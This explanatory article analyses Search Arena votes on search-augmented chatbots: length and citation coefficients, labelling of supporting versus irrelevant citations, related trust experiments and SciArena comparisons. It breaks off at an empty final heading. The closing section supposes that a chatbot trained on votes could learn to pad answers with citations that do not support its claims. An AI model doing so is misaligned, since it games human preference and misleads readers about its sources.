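# Search Arena: do voters prefer AI answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones?

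## How Search Arena collects votes and measures what they favour

In spring 2025, visitors to the public website Search Arena compared two chatbots' answers to the same question. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations unrelated to the claim beside them correlated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported it. These findings, reported in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), are all correlations.

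The chatbots in Search Arena are search-augmented models, which are language models that search the web while answering and cite pages in their answers. An ordinary language model works only from its training data, so its answers miss recent news and readers can't quickly check them. Search helps with both problems if the cited pages support the claims. Before Search Arena, researchers mostly tested such systems on factual questions with known answers, using collections such as SimpleQA (4,326 short questions) and BrowseComp (1,266 very hard ones). Those tests measure whether an answer is correct, but not whether someone who asked for a laptop recommendation was happy with it.

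Miroyan and colleagues at UC Berkeley added Search Arena as a tab on Chatbot Arena, a voting site that began in 2023 within the research group LMSYS. The site's team later formed a company, LMArena, now called Arena.

### What a voter sees

Visitors don't need an account, but they must accept the terms of service before they open the search tab and type a prompt. The site then shows answers from two models side by side, in random order and without naming the models. Each answer has clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of references. Visitors can ask follow-up questions (22.4% of conversations went beyond one turn) and can vote at any point, choosing "A is better", "B is better", "Tie" or "Both are bad". Each such comparison is called a battle. Voting is optional, and nearly half of the conversations have no vote.

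This procedure does not require voters to open cited pages. Miroyan and colleagues describe no instruction to check sources, and they remark in the notes to their released code that "humans do not always check citations".

The crowd voters are unpaid, self-selected users of a public site. Arena describes its community as including AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. An advantage over hiring judges is that each voter also wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted from it. To check whether people were clicking at random, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 samples. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The votes therefore contain a signal, but the experts picked the other answer in about a third of cases. Miroyan and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to taste,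 since many prompts have no single correct answer. Careless voting would also lower the agreement rate, and the rate alone can't distinguish between the two.

Even with the models' names hidden, a regular visitor could learn to recognise a model by its citations, because each company formats them differently. The format itself might also sway votes. The site therefore showed answers in either the company's original citation format or a common one, chosen at random. In a launch post based on about 7,000 votes, Arena reported a small but statistically significant advantage for the common format (a coefficient of 0.044, discussed below) and almost no change in the rankings. With the full dataset, Miroyan and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats.

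This randomisation covered only how the citations looked. An answer's length, the number of citations it had and the pages it cited all depended on the model that wrote it.

### The data

Search Arena collected conversations and votes from 18 March to 8 May 2025. After discarding conversations with server errors and other faults, Miroyan and colleagues kept 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. They came from 11,650 users in 136 countries, with 18.7% of users in the United States and 9.9% in Russia. A little over half of the prompts were in English, and the rest were in about 70 other languages.

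Twelve of the models were search-augmented: five from Perplexity, three from Google's Gemini series and four variants of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, lists a thirteenth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro without search, which Miroyan and colleagues included for a side experiment. All the models date from early 2025, and their makers have long since replaced them.

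Miroyan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the prompts into nine kinds, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a test set of 150. Only 19.3% of the prompts were simple factual lookups, such as "when did Leonardo paint the Mona Lisa". Another 18.6% were requests for a summary of facts from several sources, and most of the rest were requests for analysis, recommendations, explanations, instructions or creative writing. Most battles therefore have no answer key to compare the votes with, and voters who wanted to check an answer would have had to do some reading.

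### From votes to strength scores

Miroyan and colleagues rank the AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns pairwise votes into a strength score for each one. Counting wins would be cruder, because the AI models did not all face the same opponents. Some joined the site later than others, and some were selected more often.

Every model gets one number, its strength. When A meets B, only the difference between their strengths counts:

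P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, while differences of 1 and −1 give about 73% and 27%.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical procedure, estimates the strengths from the votes. Each battle becomes a row of numbers with +1 in the column for the left-hand model, −1 in the column for the right-hand model and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is recorded as 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that never met can still be compared through the opponents they share. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary.

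Leaderboards show the strengths on the chess rating scale, where a gap of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. On the Search Arena leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search scored 1,151 points and GPT-4o mini with search, in last place, scored 973. That gap is a difference of 1.02 in raw strength, so by the formula, Gemini should win about 74% of the votes between the two.

The formula allows only two outcomes, so ties have to be split or dropped. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a tie as half a win for each side in *SciArena*, a similar platform where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) dropped ties from their analysis of votes on the French government's arena. Miroyan and colleagues do not say how they handled ties. The choice slightly affects the size of the estimates, because splitting ties pulls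 every prediction towards 50% and so pulls the estimates towards zero.

### Adding features of the answer

So far the formula contains only the identity of the two models. To find out what else goes with winning, one adds a term for some measurable feature of the answers:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + β × normalised difference in the feature)

The feature might be an answer's length in words or its number of citations. The coefficient β is the feature's weight in the fitted formula, and the software estimates β and the models' strengths together from the same votes. If β is positive, answers with more of the feature won more often than the strengths of the two models alone would predict. If β is zero, the feature adds nothing to the prediction.

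Miroyan and colleagues took this method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post that introduced it to Chatbot Arena as "style control". LMSYS used it to adjust the leaderboard so that a model could not climb merely by writing long answers full of headings and bold type. The coefficients were a by-product of that adjustment, but they are the main interest for Search Arena.

What "normalised difference" means decides what one unit of β is, so it is worth getting right. LMSYS start from a relative difference:

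(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

The difference is divided by the sum because the same gap can be large or trivial. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) is trivial between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, where the fraction is 0.02, but large between answers of 40 and 20, where it is 0.33. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1. An odd consequence is that one citation against none scores the maximum of 1, the same as twenty against none.

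LMSYS then applies "normalize" to the fraction without defining the term. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built their own arena on the same method, explain the step in *RSI Arena*. They standardise the fraction over all battles, so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values typically spread. Zilinskas and colleagues read the LMSYS method the same way. Miroyan and colleagues say only that they follow it by adding "normalized differences", so β in Search Arena is most naturally read as the change that goes with one standard deviation of the relative difference.

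The citation coefficient gives the change per standard deviation of the relative difference in citations, not per extra citation. If that standard deviation were 0.4, a figure chosen only for illustration, seven citations against three would be a one-unit difference, because (7 − 3)/(7 + 3) = 0.4. Fourteen against six would also be a one-unit difference.

### How to read a coefficient

For the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues report β = 0.209. Take two equally strong models, so that the strengths cancel, and let A's answer lead by one unit in citations. The formula gives

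P(A wins) = σ(0 + 0.209) ≈ 0.55

or 55%, where equal citation counts would give 50%. A lead of two units gives 60%. If A were already the stronger model and would win 70% of the time with equal citations, a one-unit lead would correspond to 74%.

The same number can be expressed as a 23% increase in the odds of winning (the ratio of wins to losses), or as about 36 points on the leaderboard's scale. Those 36 points are roughly a fifth of the distance between the first and last models on Search Arena. The advantage is modest in any one battle, but it can change the order of models with similar scores.

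The analysis is, in Miroyan and colleagues' words, "purely correlational", so it does not show that adding citations to an answer would win it more votes. The formula does account for a model's general quality. Each model has its own strength score, so a model that is good in general and also cites a lot does not by itself produce a positive β. Both answers in a battle also respond to the same prompt, so an easy or well-documented topic does not in itself favour either one.

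Differences between individual answers remain. On a given prompt, one model's search may have gone well and the other's badly. The model with the better search would then probably have more pages to cite and more useful information to give. Its answer could win because it was more useful, but the win would be counted in β as an effect of citations. LMSYS raised the same concern about length, which may correlate with real quality, and proposed randomised trials to address it.

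Features also overlap with one another. In 137,113 French battles analysed by Zilinskas and colleagues, section headers were associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning per standard deviation when fitted alone, but only 9.1% when the model also included bold type, lists, emoji and code blocks. Answers with headers tend to have these other features too, and a feature fitted alone gets credit for those that occur with it. These percentages are not directly comparable with Search Arena's, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the plain difference rather than the relative one. The same caution still applies to Search Arena, since long answers have more room for citations.

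### Votes as training data

Votes of this kind do more than rank finished models. People cannot judge every answer that a chatbot produces during training, so developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual way to train it is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with single answers in place of whole chatbots:

P(people prefer answer A) = σ(score of A − score of B)

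Developers train the reward model until the answers that people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. LMArena wrote in 2024 that most language models are optimised this way, against either a reward model or an LLM judge (a language model that picks the better of two answers in place of a person). In slides for a 2026 conference, Miroyan and colleagues present Search Arena as data for training as well as analysis, and name Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example. Any property of an answer that helps to predict the votes, including citation count, can affect the score, and a reward model has no separate β for citations that a developer could inspect or set to zero.

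## What the votes favoured: longer answers, more citations, and citations that do not support the claim

Length has the largest coefficient of all the features that Miroyan and colleagues added to the Bradley–Terry model. The table below lists the coefficients.

The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer wins if it leads by one unit on that feature and the two models are equally strong. As before, one unit is most naturally read as one standard deviation of the relative difference.

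| Feature of the answer | β | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 53.9% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | – |
| Technical sites cited | 0.073 | 51.8% |
| Community sites and blogs cited | 0.061 | 51.5% |
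| Social media cited | 0.057 | 51.4% |
| Wikipedia cited | −0.071 | 48.2% |

Miroyan and colleagues draw confidence intervals in their charts but don't print the numbers. A textbook approximation puts the 95% margin of error on a standardised coefficient at no less than about 4/√n, where n is the number of votes. That is ±0.04 for the 12,652 votes in the full dataset and ±0.14 for the 780 conversations behind the three rows on support. The length and citation-count results are far from zero by this measure. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations are probably above zero too, but either could be half as large as reported.

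### Length

Longer answers also tended to win in general chat. In its 2024 analysis of Chatbot Arena, LMSYS found a length coefficient of 0.267 when length was the only feature in the formula. Search Arena's coefficient of 0.334 is somewhat higher, but the two are in different units if answer lengths vary more on one site than on the other.

The coefficient for answer length is positive and significant for all eight kinds of prompt that Miroyan and colleagues analysed (they left out the ninth, "other"). It is smallest for factual lookups, where answers averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for analysis and 423 for creative writing. People who asked for a single fact still tended to choose the longer answer, but less strongly.

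Miroyan and colleagues call users "biased towards more verbose responses". The coefficient alone does not show bias, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that, in about 7,000 Search Arena battles, votes also correlated with a score for how many key facts an answer covered.

### Number of citations

The citation coefficient also varies with the type of prompt. It is largest for analysis, such as weighing the pros and cons of nuclear energy, and not significant for guidance, such as how to install software. This is possibly because people can try out instructions but have to take an analysis partly on trust, though nobody has tested that explanation on these votes. Guidance also makes up only 9% of prompts. If it makes up the same share of votes, the margin of error is about ±0.12, so a real coefficient of 0.1 could easily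 go undetected.

An earlier analysis gave similar results. In April 2025, using about 7,000 votes, Arena reported coefficients of 0.255 for length and 0.234 for citations. In the May analysis, the length coefficient was almost a third higher and the citation coefficient was slightly lower. These changes are hard to interpret because Arena had added models in between, and a standard deviation in one set of battles may not equal a standard deviation in the other. The May analysis is also only a partial replication because the two datasets cover many of the same weeks.

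For its April post, Arena had a language model propose 25 differences between winning and losing answers, tested them, and found three that were significant: length, citation count and the use of particular web sources. It then estimated their coefficients from the same votes. Choosing features this way tends to exaggerate their effects, so it is reassuring that length and citation count held up when more votes came in.

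Arena fitted all its features together, and only length and citation count stayed significant, so citation count carried some information about the votes that length did not. Miroyan and colleagues also fitted a joint model on the full dataset, but they report only the adjusted rankings, not the coefficients.

Citing more sources did not guarantee a higher rank. In the April data, Perplexity's Sonar Pro with its large search setting cited two to three times as many sources as the Gemini models, but it finished behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full leaderboard. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, took the top two places, though they generally cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning. Miroyan and colleagues found that these models discard irrelevant pages as they reason.

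The Sonar Pro results also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of citations. Its large search setting feeds more web text to the model than the medium one does. The large version won 63.9% of its battles and the medium version 57.6%, a significant difference. But the large version also wrote longer answers and cited more sources, so the extra web text, the length or the citations could explain the extra wins. For GPT-4o, the same change of setting made no significant difference.

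The citation coefficient can change sign when the formula includes other features. Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient, 0.039, in researchers' votes. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed votes from the same platform in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. After accounting for length, content and the diversity of the cited sources, they found that answers with more citations won slightly less often.

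### Kinds of source

Miroyan and colleagues also grouped the cited pages by web address and added each group to the formula, alongside the total number of citations. Answers that cited technical sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow tended to win, as did those that cited community sites and blogs (Reddit, Quora, Substack) or social media. Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to lose. Each of these coefficients is at most about a third the size of the one for citation count. In the April analysis, only community sites and YouTube were significant, and neither remained so once Arena added length and citation count.

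The result for Wikipedia surprised Miroyan and colleagues, so they read some of the losing answers that cited it. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too long and broad for the question, and can be out of date when someone asks about current events. In one battle about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winning one cited a news outlet's sports section with more recent information. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by reading examples after they knew the result. It would mean voters were reacting to stale or unfocused answers, whether or not they noticed the source.

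### Checking citations against the cited pages

A citation count treats a citation that proves the claim and one that has nothing to do with it as equal. To separate them, Miroyan and colleagues had to compare claims with the text of the cited pages, which is slow and expensive. They therefore worked on a sample:

1. They drew about 100 English conversations from each of the eight kinds of prompt, 780 in all.
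2. They downloaded the cited pages, mostly with a commercial scraping tool called Firecrawl. For sites such as Reddit and YouTube they used official interfaces or video transcripts. This gave them over 20,000 documents.
3. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claim–citation pairs.
4. They gave the same model each claim with the text of its cited page, and asked whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.
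5. They counted the pairs of each kind in every answer and added the three counts to the Bradley–Terry model.

The sample differs from Search Arena as a whole. Text processing, such as translating and rephrasing, accounts for 3% of prompts on the site but about an eighth of the sample, and the sample includes no non-English conversations. Only conversations with a vote can contribute to the coefficients, so the analysis uses at most 780 votes.

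The labels describe how well a cited page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A model can state a correct fact and cite the wrong page for it, so a voter who prefers that answer has not necessarily preferred a false one.

### What counts as irrelevant

The result for irrelevant citations depends heavily on what the labelling model put under that heading. Take an invented claim, "The Harwick Bridge reopened to traffic in May 2024", and three pages that an answer might cite for it:

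- **A guide to the card game bridge.** This page is off topic, and "irrelevant" is plainly the right label.
- **A 2023 news story saying that repairs to the Harwick Bridge have begun.** The story is about the right bridge but doesn't say when it reopened. It neither supports nor contradicts the claim.
- **A bus company's notice that route 12 will cross the Harwick Bridge again from 6 May 2024.** The notice never says that the bridge has reopened, but a reader can reasonably infer it.

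The instructions to Gemini reserve "irrelevant" for a claim that is "completely irrelevant to the web content". Read literally, that covers only the card game. But there is no label for partial support, so no label fits the news story, and the bus notice could be labelled either way.

Miroyan and colleagues' description suggests that many such cases were labelled irrelevant. Among the pairs with that label, they found invented connections, but also "tangentially related sources" and inferred claims that "subtly deviate from the source content". They don't say how common each type was. The label is therefore better understood as "does not clearly support or contradict the claim". The paper's abstract similarly refers to content that "does not directly support" the claim. Saying that "voters liked irrelevant citations" could make readers think of sources as unrelated as the card game.

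The procedure could also have put good citations in the wrong group. Gemini judged one page at a time, so if a claim needed two pages, neither would fully support it alone. News pages can also change between the answer and the download. Such errors would make the two groups more alike and push their coefficients closer together.

Miroyan and colleagues say that human experts "validated a subset of the outputs", but they don't give the size of the subset or the rate of agreement. They report both for their sorting of prompts into categories. The most useful missing number would be the agreement rate for the irrelevant label.

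Miroyan and colleagues could not download some pages because of technical problems, access restrictions or licensing, and they excluded "the corresponding samples". It isn't clear whether that means single pairs or whole conversations. The loss is unlikely to be random. Newspapers and academic journals often have paywalls, so the analysis may be missing many citations to them. If they dropped only the pairs, an answer that relied on such sources would appear to have fewer supporting citations than it had.

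### Do voters treat the two kinds alike?

Miroyan and colleagues conclude from the coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273 that "users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations". Their conference poster makes the stronger claim that users "are not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources". The coefficients are too imprecise to support either claim.

The gap between the coefficients is 0.012. If each has a margin of error of ±0.14 and the two estimates are independent, the margin on the gap is about ±0.2. If the true values were 0.35 for supporting citations and 0.20 for irrelevant ones, voters would favour supporting citations, but a sample of this size could still easily produce two nearly equal estimates. Showing that the two kinds are equivalent would require deciding in advance how small a gap counts as negligible, then collecting enough votes to rule out anything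 larger.

The coefficients are also hard to compare because their units may differ. If Miroyan and colleagues standardised each count separately, as the method they follow implies, one unit of supporting citations is a different amount from one unit of irrelevant citations. Suppose the relative difference had a standard deviation of 0.3 for supporting citations and 0.6 for irrelevant ones. Equal coefficients would then mean that a relative lead in supporting citations counted for twice as much as the same lead in irrelevant ones. The paper doesn't give the standard deviations.

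Voters may have ignored the citations altogether. Long answers have more room for citations of both kinds, so both coefficients could be positive even if voters were only choosing longer or fuller answers. Miroyan and colleagues don't mention controlling for length in this analysis.

In this sample, answers with more citations in the "irrelevant" group tended to win more often. If voters had routinely opened the links and penalised bad ones, these answers might have lost more often instead.

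The result for contradicting citations was not significant, which means the data are compatible with a coefficient of zero but also with a real penalty, especially if contradictions are rare. Suppose that in 4% of battles only one answer has a contradicting citation, and in the rest neither does. The relative difference is then 1 or −1 in those 4% and 0 everywhere else, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If voters reject the contradicted answer 62% of the time, the penalty is substantial, but the coefficient is only about −0.1. With a margin of ±0.14, the analysis would fail to detect it more often than not.

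It may be possible to answer some of these questions better without collecting new votes, because Miroyan and colleagues have released the labelled citations and the analysis code. Anyone can use them to compute the intervals, test the gap between the two coefficients directly, or add answer length to the formula.

### How LMArena summarised the result

LMArena later published *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference*, a summary for a general audience by King, Miroyan and Wu. It presents the correlation as causal: "Simply having more citations makes a model more likely to win a vote." It adds that references make an answer feel credible even to people who don't click on them, although the paper reports no data on clicks or on what voters felt. The post also says that trust "is earned through transparency" and that citations help people evaluate what they read, but it doesn't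 mention the irrelevant citations.

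## Do citations themselves sway voters?

Randomised experiments suggest that citations can make people trust an answer more without making the answer any better. These experiments measured trust rather than votes, so they do not show whether citations swayed voters on Search Arena.

The positive citation coefficient has two main explanations. Voters may take citations as a sign of quality, whatever the cited pages contain. Answers with more citations may also tend to be better in ways that voters notice, such as covering more of the question. Suppose someone asks for a laptop recommendation, and one answer compares six laptops while the other compares two, each citing one review per laptop. The person could prefer the first answer because six citations suggested thorough research, or because they wanted more options. The vote alone can't distinguish these reasons, and both could apply at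 once.

### Evidence from the votes

Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that coverage and factual accuracy may correlate with the number of citations, but leave that analysis to future work. Coverage could plausibly explain some of the link between citations and votes, since *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* found that votes also correlated with how many key facts an answer contained.

In a side experiment, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general chat arena with and without search, and hid the search version's citations. Over 544 battles, voters chose the search version 143 times and the version without search 156 times, with 245 ties. On factual lookups, however, they favoured the search version (p = 0.012), so search must have improved the content of those answers enough to win votes without visible citations.

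On Search Arena, where citations were visible, Gemini 2.5 Pro without search lost to search-augmented models 126 times and won 90 times, with 99 ties. Citations may not explain the difference between the two arenas, because people ask different questions on the search tab, and Gemini faced other companies' models there as well as Google's.

The success of reasoning models also suggests that voters value more than citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited fewer sources than Gemini 2.5 Flash but won 66.7% of its battles, compared with 49.8% for Flash. However, citations could still help an answer from either model. The formula already accounts for each model's strength, so the citation coefficient can be positive even if a strong model cites little.

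The best evidence from the votes for the first explanation is Arena's April analysis, in which citation count stayed significant after Arena added length to the formula. But length is a crude measure of content, because a 300-word answer can contain five useful facts or fifteen. Even with length included, the formula can still attribute the effect of extra facts to citations.

The coefficient for irrelevant citations would be stronger evidence if Miroyan and colleagues reported an estimate that controlled for length and coverage. A page that doesn't support a claim adds little to the answer, so if voters still preferred answers with such citations over otherwise similar ones, that would suggest they were responding to the presence of citations.

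The expert check on vote quality can't separate the two explanations either. The 68% agreement has a margin of error of at least 9 percentage points, but the bigger problem is that it doesn't show why the experts and voters agreed. If a long list of sources impressed the experts too, they would have sided with the voters for that reason, even if the sources were irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues do not say whether the experts opened the cited pages.

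### A randomised experiment on trust

The way to separate citations from content is to change the citations and leave the answer alone. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and ran the experiment in March 2024:

1. Each participant typed ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered them. The site cut any answer longer than three sentences.
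2. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations with every answer, depending on a random assignment.
3. A second random assignment determined whether the citations were valid or random. Valid ones were Google results for the text of the answer, and random ones came from earlier participants' questions.
4. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The software added the citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they could not have improved it.

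The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Ratings with one or five citations were significantly higher than ratings without any, but did not differ significantly from each other. The increase is modest, less than a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation.

The published standard errors are probably too small. Ding and colleagues treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, but each participant gave ten, and some people rate everything highly. If ratings from the same person had a correlation of, for example, 0.3, the standard errors would almost double. The effect of valid citations (0.39 points after adjusting for demographics) would still be significant, but the 0.27-point gap between valid and random citations would not.

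#### Did random citations raise trust?

Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Their results support this only weakly. Valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations. Trust was 0.268 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, which makes it 0.126 points higher than with no citations. The paper reports no test of this last difference across all answers. Judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, its margin of error is about ±0.2, even if every rating is treated as independent.

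The direct test they report covers only random citations that participants checked. Answers with these citations averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). This is a poor test of random citations in general, because people who check a citation may already doubt the answer.

"Checking" a citation here meant just moving the mouse over its bracketed number, which was the only way to see the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77%. For the other answers, they couldn't tell valid citations from random ones.

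It is therefore hard to see how participants could have penalised random citations by 0.27 points on average. Some might have noticed one bad citation and become suspicious of all the later answers, but Ding and colleagues looked for this effect and found none. The gap may reflect chance differences between the 110 people who had valid citations and the 87 who had random ones.

The comparison between cited and uncited answers is more informative. Participants rated cited answers higher, even though most of the time they didn't know where the bracketed numbers led. This supports the first explanation, that the presence of citations can be persuasive in itself. However, cited answers took slightly longer to appear, and the delay could also have affected trust.

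Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, reached a similar conclusion in a larger randomised experiment with a nationally representative US sample. Reference links and citations, even wrong or invented ones, increased trust in AI search results.

#### From trust to votes

A trust rating differs from a vote in several ways. Ding and colleagues' participants saw one short answer at a time, always with the same number of citations. A Search Arena voter sees two full answers side by side, so the difference between three citations and seven may matter more. A voter may also trust both answers and choose the one that is easier to read.

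In their experiment, Ding and colleagues found a benefit from having any citation, but no clear benefit from having five instead of one. If Search Arena voters respond the same way, much of the citation coefficient could come from battles in which one answer cited nothing, which the formula treats as the largest possible gap. Refitting the formula without those battles would show how much they affect the coefficient.

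### When the voters are researchers

Voters on SciArena, a platform for questions about scientific literature, tended to vote against answers with bad citations. Zhao and colleagues started with 102 graduate students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training, and later opened the site to the wider research community. From the 20,832 votes in their dataset, they used a random sample of 3,000 to study whether citations supported the text.

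| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting) |

By the approximation used earlier, the margin of error for the 3,000 votes is about ±0.07. SciArena's voters therefore favoured answers with more supporting citations and tended to reject those with more bad ones. The coefficients for bad citations in SciArena and Search Arena differ by 0.43, with a margin of about ±0.16. That difference is also too large to put down to chance, although the units may not match exactly.

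Zhao and colleagues see this as a difference in how the two groups of voters behave. Expertise may well be part of the reason, but the platforms differ in other ways too:

- On SciArena, both models receive the same 30 excerpts from papers. On Search Arena, each model does its own search, so one model may find more useful information and more pages to cite.
- SciArena's models write plain text, and another language model puts the citations into a common style. The answers therefore differ less in appearance.
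- The citations show authors and years. A researcher may recognise a paper, or notice that it doesn't belong, without opening it.
- People come to SciArena with questions about research, so they have more reason to care about sources than someone who wants a poem.
- The original voters had training. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether it covered how to judge citations.

If better searches explain part of Search Arena's citation coefficient, the coefficient should be smaller when both models get the same papers, as they do on SciArena. It was much smaller there, but the voters' expertise could also explain that.

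Zhao and colleagues also labeled citations differently, using another model, o4-mini, and combining irrelevant citations with contradicting ones. They don't report how many of each there were. SciArena's negative coefficient could come mostly from contradicting citations, in which case it would be weak evidence about irrelevant ones.

The researchers' votes seem more consistent. When a second expert from a similar field judged 400 pairs of answers, they agreed with the original researcher 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94% of the time. The 82% isn't directly comparable with Search Arena's 68%, because Search Arena's experts judged answers to strangers' prompts on any topic.

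### Why the citation effect changes sign

Hou and colleagues reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. An answer that led by one standard deviation in citation count was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 5.3 points. An answer that led by one standard deviation in source diversity was 1.8 points more likely to win, but this result is less certain because its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 3.5 points.

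Their formula included length, the average age of the cited papers, and how much each answer said that the other did not. It also included source diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2. Eight citations to the same four papers, two per paper, also give 2, while eight citations to eight different papers give 3. Once the formula includes diversity, the coefficient for citation count mainly measures repetition, because it compares answers whose sources are equally varied.

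This can reverse the sign. Suppose, for example, that each additional source raises an answer's chance of winning by 3 percentage points and each repeated citation lowers it by 1. The opposing answer cites four papers once each.

- An answer with eight citations to six papers has two more sources and two repeats. It gains 6 points and loses 2, so it comes out 4 points ahead.
- An answer with six citations to four papers has no additional sources and two repeats. It comes out 2 points behind.

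If most answers with more citations resemble the first case, a formula with citation count alone gives a positive coefficient. A formula that holds the number of sources constant gives a negative coefficient. Both describe the same votes correctly. Zhao and colleagues estimated whether answers with more citations won more often, while Hou and colleagues estimated whether they did so when the sources were equally diverse and the answers similar in length and content.

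The extra features may be only part of the explanation. Hou and colleagues used fewer votes, left out ties and excluded battles in which either answer had no citations. If the first citation matters most, as Ding and colleagues' results suggest, excluding those battles would remove some of the advantage of citing. Hou and colleagues also standardised the raw difference between the answers rather than the relative difference.

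They then repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions with pairs of answers judged by annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them. A lead of one standard deviation in citation count was associated with a 6.5-point lower chance of winning, and the same lead in diversity with an 11.7-point higher chance. The direction matches SciArena, but with so few comparisons, the interval for citation count runs from almost zero to a loss of 12.9 points.

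The ResearchQA annotators also tended to reject answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, for example when a number in the text had no entry at the end. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning. Annotators can spot this kind of error without opening a source, while finding out that a real page doesn't support the claim takes more work.

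Hou and colleagues stress that all of these results are correlations. The results count against the idea that every reader rewards more citations regardless of what those citations add. But Hou and colleagues did not analyse the votes of ordinary Search Arena users, so the results don't show that those voters behave like researchers.

Researchers sometimes prefer more citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, a separate platform where users submit research questions and vote between the outputs of two anonymous AI systems. For literature reviews, voters favoured more citations. People who ask for a literature review want to find papers, so additional citations can make the answer more useful.

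## What the finding means for leaderboards and for training on human judgments

A high score on Search Arena means that voters often preferred a model's answers, not that the answers were accurate or that the cited pages supported them. A leaderboard can address this by publishing separate measures of accuracy and citation support next to the votes. Training is a harder case, because a chatbot trained on votes could learn to copy any feature common in winning answers, including citations that don't support its claims. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

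### Preference and accuracy

Miroyan and colleagues treat the winning answer as the one closer to the user's preferences, not as the correct one. This approach suits the many prompts that have no answer key, which a purely factual test would leave out.

Miroyan and colleagues compared votes with accuracy by running ten models on 500 of SimpleQA's short factual questions. A model's accuracy correlated with its share of battles won at r = 0.582, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. They also compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs. If two ties on SimpleQA count as agreement, 32 pairs agree and 13 disagree, so τ = (32 − 13)/45 = 0.422.

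That is weak agreement, but this test was unlikely to show strong agreement because accuracy ranged only from 89.2% to 93.2%, and each score had a margin of error of about 2.5 points. GPT-4o mini won the fewest battles (29.3%) but scored 91.2% on SimpleQA, answering three more of the 500 questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won the most battles (66.7%). With only ten models, the 95% interval for r runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so votes could be strongly correlated with factual accuracy or not correlated at all.

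The votes agreed better with ArenaHard-v2 (r = 0.844, τ = 0.556), a set of difficult chat prompts for which an LLM judge picks the better answer. ArenaHard-v2 scores ranged from 8.3% to 43.4%, which makes a correlation easier to detect. However, an LLM judge may favor the same qualities in an answer as the voters, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Neither test checks citations. A model can answer a SimpleQA question correctly and cite an unrelated page. Miroyan and colleagues recommend that future evaluations also measure factual accuracy and whether citations match their claims. A leaderboard could show these measures in separate columns, so that someone looking for a research assistant could give citation support more weight than someone who wants help with a poem.

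### What adjusting the scores can and cannot do

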